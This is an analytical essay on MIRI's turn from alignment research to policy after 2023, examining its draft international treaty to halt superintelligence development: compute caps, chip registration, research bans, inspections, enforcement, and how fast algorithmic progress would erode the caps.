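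On 29 March, TIME published an article by Yudkowsky calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, backed by force if necessary. He had refused to sign a recent open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, because he thought it asked for too little. According to his friends, he wrote, people outside the AI industry who heard about the risk of extinction for the first time said that maybe nobody should build AGI. This gave him "a tiny flash of hope", because it was a saner response than he had heard in twenty years of trying to get anyone in the industry to take the danger seriously.

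The article reached far more people than MIRI's earlier writing for technical readers. Stewart, who writes MIRI's newsletter, later reported that it was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and led to a worried question at a White House press briefing. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies how to explain the danger to the public, measured the article's effectiveness and called the numbers "actually pretty good".

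*Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* drew mixed reactions. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader thought that things were going a little better than Yudkowsky had expected a month before. Another was alarmed that such a prominent person wanted governments to commit in advance to military strikes, even against nuclear powers. Some critics accused him of calling for nuclear attacks. He replied within days that he had meant conventional strikes on data centres, and that governments should be willing to carry these out even at the risk of nuclear retaliation. One of the article's editors, who later joined MIRI's communications staff, admitted that they had not foreseen how readers would take this passage and called the wording a mistake.

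Yudkowsky wrote in a note of 31 March that he did not expect governments to adopt his proposal. He called it a last resort and said he had spent twenty years trying to make sure there were other options. Asked around the same time whether anybody in government had contacted him in a way that showed a grasp of the problem, he said no. He wrote the article because he had heard that he might be wrong to assume a ban had no popular support, and because he thought it foolish not even to say what ought to happen.

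Next, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible, warned publicly of the danger. The chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of scientists and public figures in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. These warnings made it much harder to dismiss the worry as the obsession of a few eccentrics. But the statement did not commit its signers to any action, and the three companies went on building more powerful systems.

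In December 2023 Bourgon was one of sixteen people who attended a United States Senate forum on the most extreme risks from AI. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened it by asking the guests for their "p(doom)", AI researchers' slang for the probability of doomsday. Bourgon was encouraged to see senators and their staff listening and taking notes, and wrote that MIRI would not have predicted such interest at the start of the year.

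In his *Written statement* for the forum, Bourgon (2023) was much more guarded about what governments could achieve. He called effective worldwide checks on AI development "a tall order" that would probably require unprecedented coordination. He also took the rapidly rising value of AI companies as a sign that their financial incentive to keep building more capable systems was almost insurmountable.

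### A new strategy

MIRI had started to reorganise well before the Senate forum. It put Bourgon in the senior role on a trial basis in February 2023, the month of the Bankless interview, and made the change official in June. The reception of the TIME article therefore cannot have started the change in direction, though it may have confirmed it. When MIRI announced the new leaders in October, Soares said that growing awareness of AI had opened up "new social and political possibilities" and that Bourgon was better placed than he was to use many of them. MIRI also wrote in the announcement that technical research was no longer its top priority. It continued to fund such research, but Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky disagreed about which projects were promising, so the board gave each a separate budget.

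In the January 2024 strategy update, Bourgon gave two reasons for putting policy first. MIRI had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the moderate success of its public communications had given it more hope in persuasion. He wrote that the obstacles to an international agreement were so obvious that until recently MIRI had placed "much more hope in finding some AI-alignment-mediated solution". The pivotal act was one such solution.

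MIRI's estimates of how soon AGI would arrive and how long alignment would take help to explain why it had so little hope of a technical solution. In a poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate was that AGI would arrive in nine years. The mean was 14.6 years, partly because one person answered 52. But Bourgon told the Senate that solving alignment might take several generations. Yudkowsky had suggested in TIME that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years or more. By January 2024 he had said he no longer believed that even thirty to fifty years of hard work would be enough. He thought society could not tell real alignment work from bogus work, and that people would first have to find ways to make themselves more intelligent.

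MIRI's experience is better evidence about MIRI than about the whole field. One reader of the update guessed that only ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared basic assumptions. If those assumptions were wrong, their failures would be weak evidence of how hard the problem is, and the right idea might bring rapid progress. The reader compared them to late nineteenth-century physicists, who kept searching for the ether, the substance in which they thought light travelled, until Einstein showed that they did not need it. This is a fair criticism of an estimate like Yudkowsky's fifty years, but it gives no reason to expect a breakthrough within nine years.

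Bourgon wrote that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to work. In 2022 Yudkowsky had warned people not to convince themselves that a bad plan would succeed just because they had no better one, and Bourgon avoided that mistake by being frank about the odds. Stewart was also cautious, writing in the newsletter that MIRI had become more hopeful about agreements between governments only "relatively speaking".

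Bourgon also argued that the work might be useful even if policymakers did not act soon. It could set precedents for a time when they were more alarmed, perhaps after a major AI disaster that did not kill everyone. This is in tension with Soares's argument from fifteen months earlier that an AI accident probably would not lead governments to respond well. The two arguments are compatible only if governments respond badly to disasters mainly because nobody has prepared a good response for them.

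In May 2024 MIRI published its communications strategy, which stated that its objective was to persuade major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI expected ordinary lawmaking to weaken a strong bill into an ineffective compromise. It therefore wanted policymakers to understand that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, including their own children, and thought that nothing less would produce strong enough laws. In the meantime it asked governments and laboratories to build an off switch, so that they could halt development later if they decided to.

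MIRI chose to be blunt because, it argued, other groups were already working through coalitions and compromise, and many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI but said something milder in public. It tried to persuade policymakers and their advisers, especially advisers with national security experience, and also voters, because elected officials want to please them. It did not expect to convince most recognised AI experts and did not think it had to. It left others to organise protests and demonstrate frightening AI abilities, and it looked for a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky, whose time and energy were already overstretched.

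### Why both hopes had to change

The numbers below are illustrative, not MIRI's estimates. They show how policy could become MIRI's best plan while MIRI still expected it to fail. Suppose MIRI once gave alignment research a 10% chance of leading to survival and policy a 0.5% chance, then later changed these to 1% and 3%. The last column assumes that the two plans succeed or fail independently and that either would be enough.

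| Invented case | Alignment | Policy | Better bet | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 0.5% | Alignment | 10.5% |
| Only alignment's chance falls | 1% | 0.5% | Alignment | 1.5% |
| Only policy's chance rises | 10% | 3% | Alignment | 12.7% |
| Both change | 1% | 3% | Policy | 4.0% |

Neither change alone makes policy more likely to succeed than alignment. Alignment starts out twenty times as likely to succeed as policy. Reducing alignment's chance by a factor of ten still leaves it twice as likely to succeed. If only policy's chance changes, rising sixfold, alignment is still more than three times as likely. Together the changes shift the ratio by a factor of sixty, which makes policy three times as likely to succeed as alignment.

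If alignment has probability a of succeeding and policy has probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − p). This starts at 1 − 0.90 × 0.995, or about 10.5%, and after both changes falls to 1 − 0.99 × 0.97, or about 4%. Policy is now the more likely of the two to succeed, even though the overall chance of success has fallen by more than half. An organisation can therefore turn to politics without having become more optimistic overall.

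MIRI could be gloomier than it was in 2017 even though Bourgon remarked that things looked "a little less bleak" than they had a year before. Much of the fall in technical hope came before 2023, and the rise in political hope came during that year. In the invented numbers, the overall chance would first drop from 10.5% to 1.5% and then recover to 4%.

The example simplifies by treating a halt and alignment research as separate routes to survival. A halt gives people time to make AI safe, but they still have to use that time well. Policy's 3% would therefore have to combine the chance of a halt with the chance that people make good use of it, for example a 6% chance of a halt and an even chance that it lasts long enough for people to solve the problem. Bourgon similarly wrote that technical work was unlikely to succeed unless policy gave it more time. Policy can therefore be the first thing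 to work on even for someone who cares only about alignment research.

The switch also depends on technical pessimism. One MIRI employee wrote in the discussion of the update that without the belief that nobody would solve alignment in time, they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention". The third row of the table describes someone without that belief, for whom alignment remains the better option even after the same political news.

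An organisation choosing what to work on should ask which plan is likelier to succeed and how much it can add to each. The case for policy was weaker on the second question. MIRI had about twenty years' experience in alignment, and in May 2024 it admitted that it was "relatively new to the world of communications and policy". Its best argument for policy work was that it could say plainly what other groups would not.

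### Did governments become better at coordinating?

MIRI learned from the events of 2023 that more people would listen, but very little about whether governments could make an agreement and keep it. Bourgon traced the new hope to "the way the public conversation about AI has recently shifted". None of the developments he listed was an agreement between states, or even a law in one country.

Much of the evidence also came from the United States. Page views do not show how many readers agreed with the TIME article, and a question at a press briefing shows a journalist's interest, not the government's. The Senate forum was stronger evidence because the senators taking notes could write laws, but they represented only one country, and a halt would also need China. The statement on extinction risk involved more people, but signing it did not require them to give anything up.

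More willingness to listen was still a good reason to raise the estimate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there was a 5% chance that enough people and officials would take the danger seriously, and a 10% chance that governments would then agree on a halt and make it work. Multiplying the two gives the 0.5% in the table. If the events of 2023 raised the first figure to 30% and left the second unchanged, the result is 3%. MIRI could reasonably raise its estimate sixfold without learning anything new about how rival powers behave. But public persuasion could not raise the overall chance above 10% unless it also made governments better at coordinating.

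Doubt about the first step had been part of MIRI's pessimism, so the news mattered. Yudkowsky had argued in 2017 that people would look at one another, see no alarm and do nothing. He had also spent two decades talking mainly to people in or near the AI industry, who had careers and money at stake. The reactions of 2023 suggested that these people were a poor guide to how everyone else would respond. Outsiders find it easier to say that nobody should build AGI because most of them would lose little if nobody did. But an international halt has to bind the companies and governments that would lose a great deal, and Bourgon's warning about financial incentives still applied to them.

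MIRI also had an argument that persuasion would help with coordination. Governments race to build a technology when each expects to gain by getting there first. If every major government believed that superintelligence would kill its own people no matter who built it, none would expect to gain from building it, and each would want the others to stop and be willing to stop itself. Yudkowsky relied on this reasoning in TIME when he wrote that the technology "can have no true owner". A change in beliefs could therefore leave governments mainly needing assurance that the others would keep their word.

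That argument depends on a great deal of agreement about the danger. A government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%, and expects a rival to go ahead anyway, may still decide to race. The evidence from 2023 showed people becoming worried, which is far short of the near-certainty MIRI hoped to give them. In its communications strategy, MIRI wrote that policymakers would pass and enforce strong enough laws "if and only if" they understood the danger. It is plausible that they won't do so without understanding it, but much more doubtful that understanding would be enough. Soares's own example of virus research is evidence that it wouldn't be.

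## What would MIRI's proposed halt require?

Yudkowsky set out the main demands of a halt in a few paragraphs of his 2023 TIME article. In November 2025, MIRI's technical governance team turned them into a fifteen-article draft treaty, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would ban large training runs and much AI research, put most of the world's AI chips under inspection, and let members destroy a data centre used to break its rules.

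### What Yudkowsky asked for in 2023

In TIME, Yudkowsky asked governments to shut down every large GPU cluster, track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI. They would lower the cap over the years, because better methods let developers do more with the same chips. He allowed no exceptions for governments or militaries. He would have liked to exempt AI trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology, but said he would drop the exemption at once if it complicated matters.

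The most disputed demand was that members be willing to destroy data centres by airstrike, even in countries outside the agreement. Critics thought this risked the kind of disaster that treaties are supposed to prevent. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* pointed out that the United States and China were the countries racing to develop AI, and that an airstrike by either on the other would start a war. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion headed *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one reader cited as precedents Israel's attacks on an unfinished reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007, neither of which led to war. Another replied that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons. A reader who put the chance of catastrophe below 20% called the plan "absolutely insane", but accepted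 that it made sense for somebody as sure of doom as Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky explained that he meant conventional strikes. He conceded that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them and that threatening a non-signatory would be extraordinary, but he argued that a plan requiring every country to sign voluntarily would not be viable. In the terms of his 2008 chapter, force turns a unanimous strategy into a majoritarian one, because a strong enough coalition can go ahead even if Russia, for example, refuses to join. He wanted the coalition to state the threat plainly in advance, since wars have started when one government misjudged what another would fight over.

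In a later essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky applied the idea to North Korea, which may have about fifty nuclear bombs. He thought that if North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, other countries should tell it that the site frightened both the United States and China, and should destroy the site with conventional weapons if diplomacy failed. He did not expect North Korea to respond with a nuclear attack, because that would end badly for it.

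This is an easier case than the one Vice described, because it assumes that the United States and China already agree and that the country defying them is much weaker than either. Neither of these two largest AI powers could safely use force to make the other stop. The threat of airstrikes therefore could not bring them to agree to a halt, though it might help keep one in place after they had agreed.

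### Building the off switch first

No major government was ready to halt AI development when MIRI changed its strategy, so MIRI also promoted a smaller goal, the "off switch". This would give governments the legal and technical capacity to shut down AI development later. A government that thinks extinction is unlikely could still want that capacity in case it is wrong.

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, two of the draft treaty's four authors, made the case for this approach in MIRI's May 2025 research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They compared four ways in which governments might respond to advanced AI:

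- **Off Switch and Halt.** Countries build the means to restrict dangerous AI together, and later use them to stop frontier development.
- **US National Project.** The American government races to build advanced AI and then uses it to control AI development in the rest of the world.
- **Light-Touch.** Governments leave AI companies mostly free, much as they do today.
- **Threat of Sabotage.** Rival countries slow one another's projects by threatening to sabotage them.

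Barnett and Scher favoured Off Switch and Halt, and judged that each of the others carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. A national project would depend on America's short lead. Scher (2025) objected in an August talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that racing ahead of China would leave only a couple of months to solve every safety problem. Mutual sabotage could allow more time, but only while each side could spot the other's dangerous projects early enough to disrupt them.

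Much of the work on an off switch could begin before any treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments locate AI chips, pay for research on chips that can report their own location and use, and set up hotlines between American and Chinese officials. They also ask governments not to build secret data centres, because these would make a later agreement harder to verify. These steps would shorten the time between a decision to halt and an effective halt, but they would not stop anyone from training a model.

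An off switch also becomes less effective the longer it goes unused. Chips spread to more places, and governments that come to see AI as a source of military power may start hiding chips. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to control its use as well as further training. Scher compared the situation to driving towards a cliff in fog without knowing how far away the edge is. He concluded that the driver should brake now or very soon, which is much more urgent than installing better brakes.

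### Who would join first, and who would decide

The draft treaty starts with the United States and China, where most frontier development takes place. Scher and colleagues estimated that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want the two countries to lead a coalition that eventually includes nearly every country.

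The two would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could act only when all its members agreed and could later admit others. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would run the inspections, study new developments and propose changes to the technical rules. The body's director-general could change the main limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

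Other countries would have much less say. They could recommend amendments, but the Council could adopt or reject them without a general vote. A Japanese company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need permission from American and Chinese inspectors, even if Japan had no seat on the Council. The authors still expect most countries to join once they understand the danger. They also expect the influence of the United States and China, access to AI chips and, for reluctant countries, sanctions to help persuade them. They accept that powerful countries will join only if it suits their interests, and leave negotiators to decide which other countries get seats.

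Taiwan is a special problem because it makes most of the world's AI chips and has a delicate diplomatic position. The authors suggest copying Taiwan's approach to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Taiwan is not a party to the treaty but considers itself bound by its principles and admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under an arrangement with the agency and the United States.

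### What developers could still train

The draft limits training by the number of operations a run uses, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The authors would rather limit dangerous abilities directly, but inspectors can count operations. The limits are written as powers of ten, so 10²⁴ is a hundred times as large as 10²².

| Training run | What applies |
|---|---|
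| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| New model, 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by inspectors, monitoring |
| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, unless the technical body grants an exception |
| More training for an existing model, 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Advance report, approval by inspectors, monitoring |
| More training for an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

Frontier models already exceeded the ceiling when MIRI proposed it. The Chinese company DeepSeek had used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, and OpenAI had used about 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B, a model anyone can download. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, developers had trained about thirty models with more than 10²⁵ operations. MIRI chose a low limit because it thought setting the limit too high could kill everyone, and because better methods would make models of any given size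 more capable by the time a treaty took effect.

People could keep using existing models. Developers have published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of many of them, and no government could recall every copy. The draft instead limits further training, since an old model might become dangerous if somebody improved it enough.

Suppose an American company has a data centre with 20,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that the draft uses as its unit of computing power. On the draft's assumptions, each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, so the site performs about 2 × 10¹⁹. It would pass 10²² operations in roughly eight minutes and 10²⁴ in fourteen hours. If the company is training a new frontier model when the treaty takes effect, it has to stop.

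An AI company can keep running its existing chatbot for customers. If it wants to adapt the chatbot for accountants, using 5 × 10²² operations, it must first give the technical body the training code, supervised access to all the data and an estimate of the operations needed. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, must then approve the run in writing, and either can refuse. They check that the company is using only methods on an approved list. During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and pause the run if the results look worrying.

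The company would need an exception to build a new medical model with 2 × 10²⁴ operations. The draft allows exceptions in areas such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety testing, but either the United States or China could veto one.

Both countries would find this level of access hard to accept. A Chinese official could block an American company's product after seeing how the company makes it, and an American official could do the same to a Chinese company. The proposal would bar inspectors from removing data or storage devices, but the authors acknowledge that inspections could still leak sensitive information.

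### Which chips would go under guard

Companies could evade the rules on training by using chips that nobody knew about, so Scher and colleagues would require owners to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster at a well-funded university laboratory is roughly this size.

Owners could not escape the rule by spreading chips around a building. Three servers with eight H100s each would count as one cluster of 24. Chips in different places would also count together if fast connections linked them or they worked on the same task. MIRI has changed its proposed limit. In a talk, Scher described an earlier draft that set it at eight H100s, and Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* reports the same number from Yudkowsky and Soares's book. A lower limit would leave less room for cheating, but inspectors would have many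 more small clusters to find.

After declaring its cluster, the imagined company would keep its chips, and its data centre could stay where it was, with inspectors and monitoring equipment added. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips would move to shared sites, where their owners could use them remotely, as cloud computing customers already do.

The proposal would start with the largest clusters, because these could break the limits fastest. The table gives the proposal's estimates of how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the two main thresholds, and the deadlines for officials to register them.

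| Size in H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | About 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | About 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

Someone with 16 hidden chips could reach the monitored range in a week, but would need to run them continuously for two years to reach the banned range. The authors think this makes small clusters tolerable as long as training methods do not improve much.

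The imagined data centre would be hard to hide. Its 20,000 H100s would use about 700 watts each, or 14 megawatts in total, not counting cooling. Satellites can detect the heat, the power lines and the substation. The authors think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find.

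Officials would have to rely on ordinary police work for the smaller sites. They could follow sales records, interview people who build and maintain data centres, pay owners to hand over chips, and pose as buyers on the black market. Sales records would miss many smuggled chips. The authors estimate that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

The draft treaty sets inconsistent deadlines for finding all covered clusters and moving them to declared sites. The treaty text gives countries 120 days, while an appendix allows two years for the smallest clusters. The appendix is more realistic, given how hard the authors expect these clusters to be to find, but it would also give anyone cheating two years to hide them better.

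New chips are easier to follow because few companies make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Scher guessed that about three factories in the world make the main processors for AI chips. Inspectors would track each chip from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. China is building its own supply chain, which would add more places to monitor.

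If the company bought another thousand chips, its government would have to give the technical body at least 14 days' notice and get approval before the transfer. Inspectors would keep counting a broken chip as a working one until officials had certified its destruction, since somebody might otherwise repair it and use it elsewhere.

### How inspectors would know what the chips were doing

Once inspectors have found the data centre, they still have to tell whether it is being used to answer customers' questions or to secretly train a new model, since both jobs use the same chips. The draft leaves the choice of methods to the technical body, but the authors and Scher's talk describe several.

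One is to slow the connections between groups of chips. In a large training run, each group works on different data, and after every step the groups have to exchange what they have learned. Running a finished model takes much less communication, because each group can answer questions on its own. Slow connections would therefore make large-scale training very inefficient while leaving the chatbot usable. Scher pointed out that this might stop working if developers got better at training across poorly connected chips.

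Inspectors could also ask the company to record what it had run, then repeat a small sample of the work on other chips and compare the results. If the results matched, they could be more confident in the rest of the record. Cameras and measurements of electricity, heat and network traffic would provide further checks.

Eventually, the chips could report what they were doing and shut down if somebody broke the rules. They would be hard to secure against tampering because the owner may be a government with skilled engineers, plenty of time and physical possession of the chip. Scher and colleagues accept an estimate that secure versions would take two to five years to develop. Until then, they would rely mainly on on-site inspectors.

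If the technical body decides that it cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, the draft also requires the owner to switch them off. The promise that people could keep using existing AI therefore depends on monitoring methods that Scher called "early stage research". If those methods did not work well enough, the treaty would end much of the ordinary AI use it is meant to protect.

The same rules would apply to military and intelligence computers that were large enough, even those unrelated to AI. At these sites, the technical body could rely more on automatic monitoring and give foreign inspectors less physical access. The authors admit that other members might think this unfair. It would also make inspections weakest where a government could most easily hide a project.

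Checking for new training is easier than checking whether people are using an existing model for something dangerous, such as designing a better AI. In August 2025 the authors thought existing models were not obviously good enough at such work for this difficulty to matter much. They warned that inspections would become harder, and perhaps impossible, if AI kept improving before a treaty took effect.

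### Banning research

Limits on chips and training runs would not stop progress by themselves, because researchers keep finding ways to do more with less computing power. The authors cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would take 10²⁴ ÷ 3⁴ after four years, or about 1.2 × 10²², barely above the proposed reporting threshold.

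The draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its abilities or reduce the computing power it needs
- ways to train AI across scattered sites or otherwise avoid the limits
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

The technical body would divide this work into research that countries must ban and research they may allow under supervision. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would stay legal if it did not advance AI's general abilities. The restrictions could later cover other approaches to AI, including brain-inspired ones, that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

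If an engineer at the imagined data centre stumbled on a much cheaper way to train models, she would have to report it through a secure channel run by a national agency instead of publishing it. The agency would also keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explain the limits to them and penalise those who broke the law. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had once done banned work, track where they worked and place auditors in organisations the officials were worried about.

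The authors think this is feasible because the field is small. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. An unfamiliar method in one of the medium-sized training runs that inspectors approved would also be indirect evidence that somebody had been doing forbidden research.

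Governments have restricted research before. Since 1946 American law has treated much information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen, though the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In the 1990s an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills. Scher said a ban on AI research was "only a little crazy" given such precedents, but he said one of the plan's weak points was checking that countries were obeying it.

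Restrictions on research seem hardest to enforce against the work that would matter most. Large companies would probably obey, since they need chips, staff and customers. A handful of people exploring a new approach on ordinary computers would need none of these, and Scher and colleagues accept that intelligence agencies might miss them.

### Catching cheats and dealing with outsiders

Suppose China suspects that the American data centre is secretly training a banned model. It tells the United States, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If China is not satisfied, it can ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The United States would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the Council's approval. Each country could face up to twenty such visits a year.

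But under the draft, the Council can approve an inspection only by consensus, and the United States and China both sit on it, so either can block an inspection of its own territory. If the United States refused one, that would look suspicious, but China would still not know what was inside the building.

The proposal relies mainly on espionage to fill this gap. The United States and China would each run their own checks using satellites, intercepted communications and informants, and the technical body would have to give both of them everything it learned. All members would promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and similar tools. They would also protect whistleblowers, offer them and their families asylum, and refuse to enforce contracts requiring their silence. A secret project large enough to matter would need many workers, some of whom might fear superintelligence as much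 as the inspectors did.

If the Council agreed that a member had broken the rules, it could order closer monitoring, make that member give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres, so the draft keeps the threat Yudkowsky made in 2023 but adds conditions. Except in an emergency, members must try other means first. They must publicly explain what they are attacking and why, stop once the danger has passed and take no territory. Other members agree not to retaliate.

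A member with credible evidence could use force without asking the Council first. The Council would review the action afterwards, and if it found the action unnecessary or disproportionate, it could impose the same penalties as for any other violation. But the United States or China could presumably also block a finding against itself.

The authors cite the Stuxnet computer program's sabotage of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, reportedly the work of the United States and Israel, and both countries' airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They caution that precedents for the treaty's measures show only that governments can take such measures, not that the measures will work.

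If the imagined data centre were in a country outside the treaty, the owner would have had trouble building it, because members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. The owner could still rent supervised chips in a member country, which would provide some access to AI and give the owner's government a reason to join. If the country assembled a large cluster from smuggled chips and seemed to be aiming at superintelligence, the members could apply sanctions and eventually attack the site, even though the country had never agreed to the rules.

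### Leaving the treaty

The treaty would have no end date. The Council would hold a review conference every three years, and the halt could last for decades, until the Council's members thought it safe to resume development. The proposal leaves the conditions for resuming largely open.

A country could leave the treaty if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk, which is the usual wording in arms control treaties. It would have to give a year's notice and use that year to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it could still face attack if it tried to build superintelligence. On paper, the imagined company would lose its data centre if the United States withdrew.

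MIRI recognises that the rules on withdrawal might be hard to enforce. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. MIRI's draft leaves out stronger arrangements that governments could choose, such as switches that let American and Chinese officials permanently disable each other's chips. Without them, the rules would bind a small country far more tightly than either superpower. If China or the United States left and kept its chips, the other would have to let it go ahead or risk a war.

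### What the authors concede

Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to stop. They describe the text as an example for negotiators to work from, expect governments to split it into several agreements, and call many of its numbers guesses. They believe that the treaty would have been technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments had adopted it at the time, but that new training methods or more capable AI could make it inadequate.

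They also admit that the plan has major drawbacks. People would lose the benefits of more capable AI, investors and companies would lose money, and the United States would give up its lead. They acknowledge that a government could misuse the power to monitor computers and track researchers, but argue that the present race is more dangerous to freedom because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who expects companies to build a superintelligence that obeys them. It is less persuasive to someone who doubts that superintelligence is near, since that person would weigh a definite increase in state power against a distant danger.

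MIRI's proposed treaty would leave existing AI chips in place so that people could keep using today's AI. This means a country could break the agreement and start a large training run before anybody had time to react. A stricter treaty could have governments destroy the chips and the factories that make them, in which case a country that wanted to cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild. MIRI's version relies on inspectors noticing violations quickly and other governments being willing to act.

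They do not expect governments to accept all this at once, and they sketch a hypothetical path that they do not recommend as a plan. The United States and China would begin by jointly promising not to use AI for certain purposes, including first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other vital services. The two countries would then tell each other about their most powerful systems and give warning of large training runs. After that, they would negotiate binding limits and test inspection methods together, while other countries made commitments of their own. MIRI adds that support for a policy can appear suddenly, for example after a frightening near miss or a surge of public pressure.

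The treaty might fail even when fully in operation. A member could run a secret project, or a country outside the treaty could acquire enough chips, and the authors say it is hard to predict how well their safeguards would work against either. They expect that leaders might one day have to weigh the danger that someone else is secretly building superintelligence against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building it themselves.

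## Does the proposal overcome the obstacles MIRI once thought decisive?

MIRI once expected any halt to fail because the means of building dangerous AI would spread to people no treaty could reach, and because governments would not agree to stop. The draft treaty tries to slow the spread by controlling both computing power and research, and it relies on two frightened superpowers to get most other countries to join. Members might still cheat, and progress held back for years might happen all at once when the halt ended.

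### How long would the training cap last?

A cap on training protects people only while dangerous models need more computing power than the cap allows. The draft sets the cap at 10²⁴ operations. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models his company, Anthropic, released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A developer under the cap could use at most a hundredth of that number.

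Better methods would shrink this gap. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated how fast methods improve. They combined results from 38 standard tests to score 179 models on a single scale of ability. They then compared models of different sizes within each generation of Meta's Llama, which Meta had trained with the same methods. On average, the score rose by 0.168 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of computing power. Among the best models, better methods added about 0.297 to the score each year with computing power held fixed. The computing power needed to reach a given score therefore fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

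If methods improve by a factor of g each year, a hundredfold gap closes in ln 100 ÷ ln g years. At sixfold a year, that is 4.61 ÷ 1.79, or about 2.6 years. The table also shows how long it would take until the same models could be trained with 10²² operations, below which nobody would have to report a training run.

| Yearly gain from better methods | Years until 10²⁴ is enough | Years until 10²² is enough |
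|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 11.4 | 22.7 |
| 3-fold (the draft's assumption) | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues' central estimate) | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 50-fold (the top of their range) | 1.2 | 2.4 |

The last column matters because 16 H100s, the most anyone could keep without declaring them, can perform 10²² operations in a week. At sixfold a year, it would take about five years before someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster could train the equivalent of a 2026 Claude model.

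These figures are rough. Ho and colleagues gave a range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, mainly because their estimates of how much extra computing power helps differed across Llama generations. The first two generations implied gains of fivefold and fourfold a year, and the third implied twentyfold, which the researchers trusted less. The starting point is uncertain too. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion of Anthropic's disclosure, Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" models need not include the strongest ones. He considered a case in which one of those had needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations. That would make the gap three times as large, but with sixfold gains a year it would add only about seven months.

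The calculation may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that better methods help small training runs as much as large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many methods give little benefit in small runs and more in large ones. In its invented example, one technique makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. Developers limited to runs below 10²⁴ operations might therefore get much less than the sixfold gain.

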